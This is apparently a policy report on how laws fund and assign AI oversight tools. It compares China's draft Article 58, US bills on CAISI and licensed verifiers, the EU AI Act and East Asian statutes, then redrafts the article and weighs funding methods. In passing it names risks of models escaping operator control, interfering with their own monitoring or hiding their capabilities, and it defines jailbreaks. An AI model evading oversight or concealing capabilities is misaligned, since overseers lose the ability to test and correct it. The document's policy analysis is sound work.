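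Article 20 resembles the scholars' Article 58 but directs support elsewhere. The scholars wanted the state to support people who develop monitoring and assessment technology. Under the enacted article, the state supports algorithms and infrastructure and is to strengthen monitoring, but it doesn't promise to help anyone build the tools. The newsletter AI Safety in China, also by Concordia AI, notes that Article 20 is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no new obligations for developers, and interprets it mainly as a policy signal.

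The amendment's penalties are far more definite. Network operators that fail to stop the spread of prohibited information face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and up to 10 million yuan if the consequences are particularly severe.

The government also published draft rules on AI ethics in 2025 and a final trial version in April 2026. The draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the review. Its Article 5 promotes services for risk monitoring and early warning, testing and assessment, certification and advice, with extra support for small companies.

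Article 5 is even vaguer than Article 58 about who must act. In the English translation, the services "shall be" promoted and strengthened, without even "the State" as the subject. But under the draft, an organisation that needs a review and lacks qualified staff must find somebody to do it, so the services will have customers whether or not a ministry subsidises them. That makes the clause more useful than its wording suggests, at least for services that a single customer will pay for.

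A comprehensive AI law has taken longer than many scholars hoped. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 work plans, then replaced it in 2025 with a general promise to advance legislation for AI's "sound development". Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter of the Scholars' Draft, argued that the change did not make the law less important or urgent, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Other laws had passed after being dropped from the annual plans.

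Official language became more urgent in 2026. On 3 November, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, said China would speed up "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation. Caixin reported the next day that China still had no national AI law (*中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Scholars at Zhejiang University had published another draft in October.

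It is uncertain how much of the scholars' wording will survive. Drafts of this kind sometimes feed directly into an official bill. But according to Webster and Zhou's forum, a team of scholars working on a privacy law at a government office's request finished its draft in 2005, and the effort then stalled for years. Little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The AI drafters also still disagree among themselves. The editors who introduced Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*, a set of essays by members of both groups, wrote that the aims, structure and specific rules of an AI law were all still in dispute.

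### Do the tools serve censorship?

Critics can reasonably object that a Chinese clause on monitoring and warning would pay for censorship, and current practice gives them plenty of evidence. China's first national standard on generative AI security, from 2024, requires companies to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, of which 96% must be acceptable. Most of the standard concerns the content of training data and model answers. It mentions deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons as long-term risks but, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*, contains no concrete measures against them.

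The emergency response guidelines of September 2025 follow the same pattern. They came from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, and are the closest thing China has to an official manual for AI early warning. They cover real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, automatic alerts and reports to regulators. AI Safety in China reports that the guidelines give large-scale misinformation threatening national security as an example of the most serious kind of incident and do not mention loss of control over AI.

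Enforcement also concentrates on content. In July 2026 the internet regulator announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Some of this enforcement addresses non-political harms. In 2025 Shanghai's regulator took action against three AI services, citing violations that included cloning a user's voice without consent, generating instructions for exposing people's private details, and producing pornographic images.

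Both drafts also contain provisions that would be of little use to a censor. The Model Law would require providers of high-risk AI to ensure that people can intervene and take over while a system is running by itself, and developers of foundation models to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders. The Scholars' Draft includes a provision on aligning general-purpose AI with human values. Official interest in such risks has grown since. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in September 2026 the regulator itself drew attention to loss of control and biological risks.

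The objection is strongest against monitoring. Software that scans conversations for requests to make nerve gas can also scan them for banned slogans, and changing its purpose takes little more than a new list of terms. The objection applies less to tests for dangerous capabilities, because measuring whether a model can break into a power station's network reveals nothing about a user's opinions. Whether compliance software does good or harm depends on the rules it helps to enforce. In China, the rules with the clearest criteria and the largest fines concern content, so companies and officials would probably spend undirected "safety" money there first. A drafter who borrows the wording of Article 58 for another country should therefore list the risks that the tools must address and exclude lawful speech from that list.

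### What "the state supports" achieves

Wang and colleagues explain that Chinese legal rules have four tiers: national laws at the top, then the State Council's regulations, then departmental and local regulations, and finally many lesser official documents. A clause in a national law that begins "the state supports" sets priorities for the lower tiers. Officials can cite it when they want to start a programme, and ministries can base more detailed rules on it. It also lets the legislature take a position on AI without settling what a full AI law should contain. But the clause has no practical effect unless a ministry or local government acts on it.

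Lower-tier rules mostly promote industry. Wang and colleagues find that local AI regulations typically repeat existing provisions and encourage regional development without creating new legal norms. According to AI Safety in China, President Xi Jinping promised AI developers tax incentives, government procurement and financing in April 2025, and also called for systems of "technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". These are almost the same tools as those in Article 58, but the promised incentives were for AI development in general, not specifically for these tools.

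Funding for AI development has followed. Officials said in August 2025 that the government would increase investment in major AI projects (Tan and Ouyang, 2025, *AI set for greater policy support*). By October 2026, a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had invested in a batch of projects.

Grants for safety research have been tiny by comparison. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes three calls for proposals from the national science foundation. One offered 3 million yuan in total and listed safety work under two of its six research directions. Another offered 20 million yuan and included safety under one of its 11 directions. If the foundation had divided each sum equally among the directions, safety would have received about 2.8 million yuan in total, or less than $400,000. The third, with the telecoms company China Unicom, offered 2.6 million yuan per project.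 Only one of its 19 directions, on speech synthesis models, included work on value alignment and bias. These figures are from 2024, and funding may have grown since.

Local subsidy rules show how a Chinese government writes a clause it intends to fund. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, refunds half of what a company spends on computing power for large models, up to 20 million yuan a year. One company can thus claim as much in a year as the science foundation offered for all eleven directions of its call. Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区工业和信息化产业发展专项资金关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展实施细则（修订稿）* specifies the office in charge, the fund that pays and the documents a company must submit. If claims exceed the budget, the office reduces every grant in proportion. Longgang based these rules on its own funding policies, so it did not need a national AI law. It could use the same format to refund half the cost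 of an independent safety test.

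## Laws and bills that name a body and a task

Article 58 of the Model Law gives no one a task, so no one could break it. Bills before the US Congress contain several operative clauses that do assign tasks. The EU, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan have already enacted provisions on testing and assurance, though some of these provisions require very little.

### A legal basis for CAISI

CAISI tests models, but no statute requires it to exist, so a Commerce Secretary could close it or give it other work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would give it a legal basis for five years. The 16 June draft gives the Secretary 60 days from enactment to establish the center within NIST and three months to appoint a director. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

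The director "shall" carry out eight duties. These include evaluating and improving defences against misuse and attack, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and model theft. The director must also set up voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators to test frontier systems, in classified settings where necessary. Other duties are to evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and to help NIST's laboratories write voluntary testing standards.

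Within 180 days, the center must publish a definition of the frontier systems it covers, based on what they can do. It must also run a research programme to measure AI capabilities over time. A definition based on capabilities is better than a fixed threshold of computing power, because the center can revise it as it learns more. But the voluntary agreements will have no clear scope until the center publishes the definition.

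The center must publish its standards and "may" publish its evaluations. Anything a developer shares stays confidential unless the developer consents, and no government may use it to regulate that developer's related activities. Developers will cooperate more readily on these terms, but a regulator could not act on the test results it most needs.

The bill would let the Secretary hire scientists and engineers outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. CAISI probably needs this. The White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported.

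The bill caps appointments "under this subsection" at 15. The same subsection contains the general power to hire staff, so a literal reading would let the Secretary appoint only 15 people of any kind. The drafters presumably meant to limit only "critical technical experts", which is how Roll Call describes the cap. Replacing "subsection" with "paragraph" would resolve the ambiguity. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the amendment because the right number was not yet clear.

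The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, but according to Saxena it had not reached the House floor by 17 September. The bill has been uncontroversial, probably in large part because it denies the director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. Its rules of construction repeat this limit.

### Twenty-seven duties

Section 102 of the June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the center's director 27 duties. Some are central to oversight, such as evaluating AI systems and licensing outside auditors. Others have little to do with it, such as keeping a list of high-priority occupations for training and examining how the government could use AI against fraud.

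A long list of duties makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because a director who neglected model testing could truthfully report progress on two dozen others. The eight duties in H.R. 9363 are easier for a legislature to check, but the bill drops a useful one from the discussion draft, which would have the center catalogue the evaluation methods that industry and academia already use and test whether they work. This would help buyers who cannot tell a good test from a bad one.

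The discussion draft also divides the work among several bodies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, section 401 would require the Energy Secretary and NIST to set up a testbed programme with the national laboratories, partly to develop reproducible automated evaluations. Section 422 would create prize competitions on topics including interpretability.

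The draft's operative clauses contain errors in cross-references and defined terms. The draft requires the director to consult other agencies on the evaluations in paragraph (1)(C), but the evaluations are in (1)(B). It also defines "foreign adversary" but gives the director duties concerning a "foreign competitor", which it does not define. These errors are easy to fix before enactment, but afterwards a reluctant agency can use them as an excuse not to do the work.

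The sponsors have not introduced the full draft, which would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Safety groups immediately criticized the override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Moving the CAISI provisions separately in H.R. 9363, without the override, may improve their chances of passing.

### Smaller jobs for NIST

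The Science Committee approved three other bills on 25 June that would each give NIST one kind of oversight tool to work on.

The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333), a bill for a voluntary register of AI flaws, passed 29–0. According to the House Science Committee, NIST would consult CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, in setting up the register. Legis1 compares the planned database to the one NIST already runs for software vulnerabilities, so NIST would have a working model to start from. The bill also supports common definitions. Without them, two companies could report the same fault under different names.

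The pilot on model documentation is in H.R. 6461, the READ AI Models Act, which is partly meant to let consumers compare models. The documentation might contain the fields that Trahan's office lists for the matching section of the discussion draft: the model's name, developer, release date, training-data cutoff, supported languages, terms of service, guidelines and performance metrics. Most of these would be more useful to a customer than to an auditor. Someone checking a safety framework also needs to know which tests the developer ran, which version of the model it tested, and what it did about the results.

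H.R. 8893, the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, would direct NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content. It would also create task forces on malicious uses of generative AI. The bill addresses fraud and fake images and would contribute little to the testing of dangerous capabilities.

The version of a bill matters here too, because the committee replaced the whole text of at least one of the day's bills, H.R. 9334, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

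### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would create demand for evaluation tools and leave private organisations to supply them. Very large frontier developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed private assessor. A developer counts as very large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

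The Illinois auditors will check whether a company followed its own framework. An IVO would also have to judge whether the framework is good enough, meaning that the company's precautions ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment requires much better tools, since nobody can learn what a model can do by checking a company's paperwork.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Each applicant would submit a plan covering its benchmarks, its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if technical change made the methods obsolete. This provision deals with ageing tests better than the others discussed here, because an assessor that neglected its tests would lose its business.

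The assessments then follow a tight schedule:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends its own response to the Under Secretary.

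For existing developers, the duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work. This makes it less likely that compulsory assessments start before anyone can do them properly. But if no organisation qualifies, the duty never starts, and the bill does not pay anyone to become qualified. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes all nine sections, and none authorises appropriations. The bill requires developers to pay registration fees, but these only cover the cost of registration.

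The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, how independent they are of the AI industry and what keeps others out of the market.

The discussion draft made one center responsible for both licensing verifiers and developing test methods. The two newer bills separate these tasks, and neither requires CAISI to supply tests to the verifiers. CAISI's standards could still reach the verifiers, because the Under Secretary must consider existing best practices and methods when setting minimum requirements for assessments.

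The bills also emphasise different dangers. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. H.R. 9363 lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as examples for CAISI to test. Its wording would permit tests for loss of control, but a director short of staff would probably start with the listed dangers. If Congress wants verifiers to judge a risk, it should name that risk in the mandate of the body that develops the tests.

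The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no later action as of 9 September.

### Testing support and sandboxes in the EU

The EU's AI Act is already law, and two of its articles task public bodies with supporting oversight. Article 84 requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". Most of their tasks come from an older regulation on product checks: testing products at the request of authorities, giving independent advice and developing new methods of analysis. A national regulator without its own AI laboratory could therefore ask one of these bodies for help. The article does not specify a budget for them or a deadline for designating them.

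Since 2023 the EU has also co-funded testing facilities for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. These mainly help companies test products before selling them. They are no substitute for what Article 84 describes, because a regulator investigating a company needs a tester that does not depend on that company for business.

Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or one shared with other states. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which a company develops and tests an AI system with guidance from regulators. The 2024 text set a deadline of 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU legislators negotiated a later date. Some countries started early, including Denmark, which opened one in 2024.

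The sandbox provision is more complete than Article 84. Member states must allocate "sufficient resources", although the Act gives no figure. A company leaving the sandbox receives a report it can use as evidence of compliance, and small firms generally take part for free. The authorities must report every year and publish at least an abstract. But a sandbox helps companies that want to comply and volunteer to take part. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a frontier model is dangerous if its developer did not want to find out.

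### South Korea, Taiwan and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 says the Minister of Science and ICT "may" operate an AI safety research institute to analyse risks, study evaluation methods and work on standards. The institute had already opened in November 2024. Because the article permits the institute but does not require it, this wording would not prevent a later minister from closing it.

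Article 30 is the closest to the Model Law's Article 58, but it names a minister instead of "the state". The minister may support voluntary verification and certification of AI through guidelines, research, equipment and training, and may help smaller firms pay for these checks. Public bodies that use high-impact AI, the Act's term for systems with serious effects on people's lives or rights, must give priority consideration to products that have passed such a check. This requirement is probably the most effective part of the article, because it gives companies a commercial reason to pay for a check even if the minister never awards a grant.

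Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. The Act makes the Ministry of Digital Affairs and other agencies responsible for providing or recommending AI evaluation tools and methods for each industry's authorities to use. This suits regulators of hospitals or banks, who know their industries well but may never have tested a model. However, the words "or recommending" leave a large gap, because a ministry can recommend somebody else's tool without building, funding or checking anything. Taiwan's ministry had already opened an AI evaluation centre in 2023.

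Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 uses firmer language but does not assign this work to a particular body. Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and advise companies and researchers based on its findings. The Act also creates a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national AI plan, which can assign the tasks later. The Act does not name the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024.

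### The provisions compared

In the table, "must" means a legal duty and "may" means a power the body can choose not to use. The columns on money and reporting cover only the provision itself, and other laws may provide funding or require reporting.

| Provision | Verb | Responsible body | Tool | Money | Who may use the result | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (US bill) | Must evaluate | CAISI | Tests of frontier systems, voluntary standards | $20 million a year authorised | Everyone for standards; the director decides on evaluations | Yearly, to two committees |
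| Discussion draft, section 102 (US) | Must carry out 27 duties | CAISI | Tests, methods, licensing of verifiers | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees | Agencies, companies, the public for some outputs | Yearly, to two committees |
| FRONTIER Act, section 5 (US bill) | Must license | Under Secretary for AI Security | Private assessments of very large developers | None authorised; developers hire the assessors | Government in full, the public with redactions | GAO yearly, on the market |
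| AI Act, Article 84 (EU) | Must designate | European Commission | Testing on request, new methods, advice | No sum | Authorities, the Commission, the AI Board | None |
| AI Act, Article 57 (EU) | Must establish | Member states' authorities | Supervised testing environment | "Sufficient resources" | Participating companies | Yearly, with a public version |
| AI Basic Act, Article 12 (South Korea) | May operate | Minister of Science and ICT | Safety institute, evaluation methods | No sum | No rule | None |
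| AI Basic Act, Article 30 (South Korea) | May support | Minister of Science and ICT | Verification and certification | Possible help for small firms, no sum | Companies that seek a check | None |
| AI Basic Act (Taiwan) | Provide or recommend | Ministry of Digital Affairs and others | Evaluation tools and methods | No sum | Industry regulators | None |
| AI Promotion Act, Articles 13 and 16 (Japan) | Must issue guidelines, study and advise | The state | Guidelines, analysis of cases | No sum | Companies and researchers | None |
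| Model Law, Article 58 (China, scholars' draft) | Supports, encourages | The state | Monitoring, assessment, emergency response, compliance technology | None | No rule | None |

Whether a law requires or only permits a testing body is a poor guide to whether one exists. The United States, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan all set up testing bodies before a statute required it, and South Korea's law still does not. A legal requirement is most useful later, when a new government loses interest in the work.

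Too few of the provisions specify who may use the results. A public body can build a test but be unable to share it with the inspector, auditor or foreign institute that needs it, because the developer supplied some of the information in confidence. H.R. 9363 at least allows the center to share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

### Article 58 rewritten

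The following redraft turns the scholars' sentence into a duty that a specific body could fail to carry out. It assigns the task to the National AI Office proposed in the Model Law, though drafters elsewhere can substitute a safety institute or standards agency. The dates are illustrative. The redraft is much longer than the original and gives opponents more to object to, which is one reason legislatures like declarations.

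> 1. The National AI Office shall build the tools in paragraph 2, or pay others to build them, and shall keep them up to date.

If a law says "shall", the legislature can question the responsible body when a tool does not appear. In the Model Law, "shall" would also make the sanctions in Article 70 usable against the Office. But an office with a duty and too little money will do the cheapest thing that counts as compliance. "May" would let the Office drop a useless tool without breaking the law, but would also let it do nothing. The redraft therefore uses "shall" for the main task and "may" for decisions that need judgement. It leaves out "recommend" because of the gap in Taiwan's law. The duty to keep tools up to date will be expensive, but tests quickly become outdated.

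> 2. The tools are (a) tests of whether an advanced AI model can help build biological or chemical weapons, attack computer networks or escape its operator's control; (b) a register of AI faults and incidents; (c) a procedure for alerting the authorities that must act on a serious incident; and (d) software for checking the records that this Law requires companies to keep.
>
> 3. The Office may add a tool to this list after publishing its reasons and inviting comments. It shall not spend money under this Article on finding or restricting lawful speech.

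A fixed list makes it clear what the Office should build first and easy to see what is missing, but it becomes outdated. A list from 2023 might well have left out agents that interfere with their own monitoring. A fully open list avoids that problem but would let officials spend the whole budget on whatever they already wanted, which in China would probably be content control. The redraft fixes the starting list and allows additions, with some delay while the Office publishes its reasons.

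The ban on speech restrictions would be valuable in a country that strongly protects speech, but it would achieve little in China, where much political speech is already unlawful. The better safeguard there would be to delete the power to add tools, so that the Office would have to return to the legislature for new ones.

> 4. The state budget shall show the money for this Article on a separate line each year. The Office shall publish an estimate of what the tools cost and name any tool that it cannot build or maintain with the money provided.

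Putting a sum in the law would help the Office hire people and sign long contracts. It would also require legislators to choose a number before anyone knows the cost, the problem Obernolte faced with CAISI. Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, supported a higher figure for CAISI but did not want the question to endanger the bill. Leaving the amount to the budget avoids that argument and lets spending change with costs, but a budget can eliminate the programme's funding without public debate. The separate line and the list of unfunded tools make a cut visible, although they cannot prevent it.

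> 5. Companies, universities and research institutions may compete for this money. A developer shall not build a test that the Office will use on that developer's own models.

Like Article 58, the redraft is open to almost any organisation. Its second sentence deprives the Office of some expertise, since developers know their own models best. Developers could still advise on a test without controlling its contents.

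> 6. The Office shall publish its methods and software free of charge. It shall keep secret any test questions in current use and any details that would help an attacker, sharing them only with inspectors and outside testers it has approved.

Open release lets researchers find mistakes and small companies use the tools for free. But publishing a test for weapons knowledge could teach readers something dangerous, and developers could train on the questions. Keeping the test completely secret would prevent both, but nobody outside the Office could then tell whether it was any good. The split in paragraph 6 lets approved outsiders check the secret part. The Office has to pay for secure storage and vetting, and it may never approve a researcher it dislikes. A stricter version would let rejected applicants appeal to another body.

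The fault register needs its own rule on when the Office publishes a flaw. A fixed waiting period would give the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers could read about it, and the Office could shorten the period if attacks had already begun. If publication instead required the developer's consent, as it does under H.R. 9363 for information from developers, an embarrassing flaw might stay hidden indefinitely.

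> 7. The Office shall open the register and the alert procedure within 12 months and have a first set of tests in use within 18 months.

Dates make delay obvious, and these follow the order in which the Office could reasonably finish the work. A register can start with a simple form and a few staff, while a useful weapons test takes longer to prepare. The Office might release a weak test to meet the deadline. The law could instead count the deadlines from the day the money arrives, as the FRONTIER Act counts from the first licence, but then a government could postpone everything by not paying.

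> 8. The Office shall report publicly each year on what it spent, which tools are in use, who used them and which are no longer useful. After three years, a reviewer from outside the Office shall recommend whether to keep, change or end each tool, and the legislature shall respond within six months.

American drafters often prefer a sunset, which ends the law on a set date unless Congress renews it. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years and section 102 of the discussion draft after three. A sunset makes Congress decide whether to renew the law, and it reassures people who fear a permanent bureaucracy. But a good programme can also lapse because of an unrelated dispute. For example, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. Roll Call reported that its long-term renewal has stalled, partly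 because of political objections to the cybersecurity agency CISA.

Under the redraft, the tools continue while the legislature considers the review, so specialists have less reason to leave as the date approaches. The drawback is that legislators can respond with a letter and change nothing. A drafter who worries more about waste than about interruption could apply a sunset to individual tools and leave the Office's basic duty in place.

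## Choosing how to pay, how much and for how long

The redraft of Article 58 lets an office build its tools or pay others to build them, and leaves the amount of funding to each year's budget. A government can fund the work through its own institute, research grants, prizes, public purchasing, tax credits or shared computing. It can cover the cost from general taxation or a levy on developers.

### A public institute

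An institute with its own staff suits work that is secret, urgent or continuous, and testing unreleased models for dangerous capabilities is all three. The state can give the institute's employees security clearances and send them to a developer at short notice. It also owns the tests they write and decides what they test next.

Britain's AISI is the obvious example to follow. The 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million, according to Out-Law News, a legal news service. AISI tests AI models and gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which testers elsewhere also use.

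Outsiders may not notice when an institute fails, because much of its work is confidential and it can keep publishing reports while its best engineers leave and its tests fall behind the models. A legislature should therefore ask how many technical posts are vacant, how old the tests in use are, and which major releases the institute did not test.

Canada's AI safety institute, which opened in November 2024, has C$50 million over five years and does much of its research through two existing bodies, the research organisation CIFAR and the National Research Council. C$10 million a year is too little to support a testing staff on the British scale, but it does keep some specialists in the country who can judge other governments' tests. That may be enough for a country with few frontier developers.

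### Grants and prizes

Grants are better for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do. In July 2025, AISI launched its Alignment Project with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. By February 2026, the fund had grown to about £27 million and AISI had chosen the first 60 projects. A programme like this reaches university mathematicians and computer scientists who would not take a government job.

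Researchers control what a grant produces, and ministers usually cannot redirect the work halfway through. Failure takes years to show, and it typically takes the form of a respectable paper on a method that no inspector ever uses. A funder can reduce this risk by setting aside part of the money to turn the best results into working software.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) takes bigger risks. Its programme directors choose a goal and can move money between teams. The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is meant to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, for use in places such as power grids. Trout pointed out that insurers would not fund anything so speculative. If ARIA is choosing properly, many of its projects should fail, so a failed project is weak evidence of waste, and I would worry more if ARIA never stopped a project.

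A more basic problem with American research grants is that the total funding is unpredictable from year to year. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university computer science, had $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the president requested $3.96 billion and a House committee proposed $7 billion, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, a social science association. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion. A range that wide makes it hard for a laboratory to plan a four-year study of AI monitoring.

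The House committee's report also contains a support clause much like the Chinese ones. It directs the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, to support a national centre that would validate tools for detecting AI-generated evidence. COSSA notes that the report provides no additional funding. The institute's whole budget would stay at $22 million, so money for the centre would have to come from other research.

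With a prize, the funder pays only for success, so it spends little if nobody succeeds. Prizes work best if the organisers can define success in advance and check it quickly. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help, and the organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they knew which ones the systems should find. The winning team received $4 million in August 2025, and finalists released their systems for anyone to use.

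Prizes are hard to judge for much oversight work because organisers have no known answers to check entries against. They could hide a known bad behaviour in a model and reward whoever finds it, but success would not prove that the method also works on behaviour nobody planted. Small teams also have to pay their own costs until the prize is awarded. Nobody has to maintain the winning tool afterwards, so a law that creates a prize should include a maintenance contract for the winner.

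Governments use similar names for different funding methods. The British budget package of October 2026 includes a £25 million "challenge fund" for AI and cybersecurity firms. If such a fund pays before the work is done, it is a grant competition, and its managers have to monitor progress as they would for any grant.

### Purchasing and tax credits

Public purchasing can create a market for a tool that exists only as a prototype. In its AI hardware plan, the UK government promised to spend £150 million on novel chips from start-ups and other innovative British firms, as part of a £750 million supercomputer. A regulator could do the same for audit software, for example by publishing sample company records with hidden violations and promising to buy 50 licences of any product that finds nearly all the violations.

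When the state buys software, it controls the specification, but the supplier keeps the product. A badly written specification produces software that passes the acceptance test and then goes unused, so a good check is how many inspectors still use it a year later. A purchasing preference, such as South Korea's rule that public bodies must give priority consideration to verified AI products, costs the state much less. But it can reward suppliers for getting easy certifications if the state has not decided which checks count.

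Agencies can also buy services from each other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that other departments could pay CAISI to evaluate models for them, but regards this as a stopgap. A testing body that depends on these orders will test what departments want to use, and won't be paid to look for dangers they have not thought of.

Tax credits leave almost every decision to the company. They are useful for routine work that many firms must do and can document, such as buying record-keeping systems, but they easily pay for work that firms would have done anyway. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on testing, and a 20% credit leads it to spend $55 million. The state gives up $11 million in tax and gets $5 million of extra testing. If the credit applied only to the increase, the state would give up $1 million for the same result.

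A tax credit has no built-in limit on its total cost, because any company that qualifies can claim it. Companies will also classify more of their engineering as safety work in order to claim the credit. The first sign of this would be a jump in claims without a matching rise in safety staff or published tests. I know of no national tax credit specifically for AI oversight tools, so the drafts by Chinese scholars remain the closest thing to a model.

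### Shared computing

Publicly funded computing helps researchers with good ideas whose universities cannot afford the experiments. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot since 2024 in which federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data and software. It has supported several hundred projects. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

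The House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that without shared resources advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors by large companies", Roll Call reported. This is a reasonable worry, but cheap computing removes only one obstacle, because researchers still cannot examine a company's best model unless the company allows it.

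Britain has set aside more, with £2 billion for AI from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to the trade publication Highways Magazine. Part of the money is to expand the national AI Research Resource twentyfold. As with California's CalCompute, very little of a budget like this may go to oversight.

Whoever allocates the computing hours decides which research gets done. A law can reserve a share, perhaps a tenth, for evaluation and monitoring research, and release unused hours to other users after three months so that the machines do not sit idle. If safety researchers regularly leave their share unclaimed, they probably lack something else, such as engineers or access to models.

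### A levy on developers

The six methods above cost taxpayers money unless the state recovers it from developers. The June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, for example, would let CAISI's director charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) and to the private organisations licensed to verify them. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs.

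The money would go into a separate Treasury account that the director could spend from without a further appropriation or a yearly deadline, so a late budget would do much less damage. The state would keep control of the tests, because a developer could not withhold a compulsory fee to punish the center for a bad result.

Such a levy cannot start quickly because the director would first have to set the fees through a formal rule with public comment, which could easily take a year. The draft also leaves open whether the fees would replace the $100 million a year it authorises or add to it, and lawmakers may appropriate less once fee income arrives.

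A fee in proportion to revenue or to spending on training would be fairer than an equal split. If eight developers split a $100 million bill equally, each would pay $12.5 million, which is 2.5% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and trivial for the largest. The arrangement is failing if the center's income swings from year to year because one company merges, moves abroad or drops below the threshold, or if the center avoids necessary work to keep its bills down.

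### What CAISI has and what it might get

CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 is less secure than the usual summary of Congress's funding statement suggests. Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service, quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million through CAISI. NIST could therefore give the center less than $10 million and still comply.

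CAISI had about $15 million to spend that year, by IFP's count. Of that, $5 million was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends agencies money to improve their systems. Agencies normally have to repay loans from later budgets. Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed, then withdrew, an amendment to the CAISI bill that mentioned reimbursement of loans.

The president asked Congress for a large increase for fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing, puts the request at $27 million for the center, while a June presentation by NIST (2026) gives $28 million. The higher figure seems to include $0.947 million of adjustments to the existing budget as well as the $16.053 million expansion. The request would pay for 34 new AI posts, or about $472,000 per post if the whole expansion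 were spent on them.

The rest of NIST, which CAISI relies on for expertise, would shrink. The agency's laboratories had $843.9 million in fiscal 2026. The request would give them $729.2 million and the House committee's bill $725.4 million. Under the request, funding for biotechnology measurement would fall by a third, from $57 million to $38 million. That cut matters to CAISI because it is supposed to find out whether models can help build biological weapons. IFP suggests moving money to CAISI from NIST's main research account, but that will be harder if negotiators from both chambers settle near the House figure for the laboratories.

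As of 5 December 2026, Congress has not enacted a fiscal 2027 appropriation for CAISI. The Senate committee's summary lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no separate figure for the center. Until the stopgap law expires on 11 December, the center is presumably funded at roughly last year's rate, as is usual under such laws. Its managers therefore cannot safely hire for 34 posts that may never be created.

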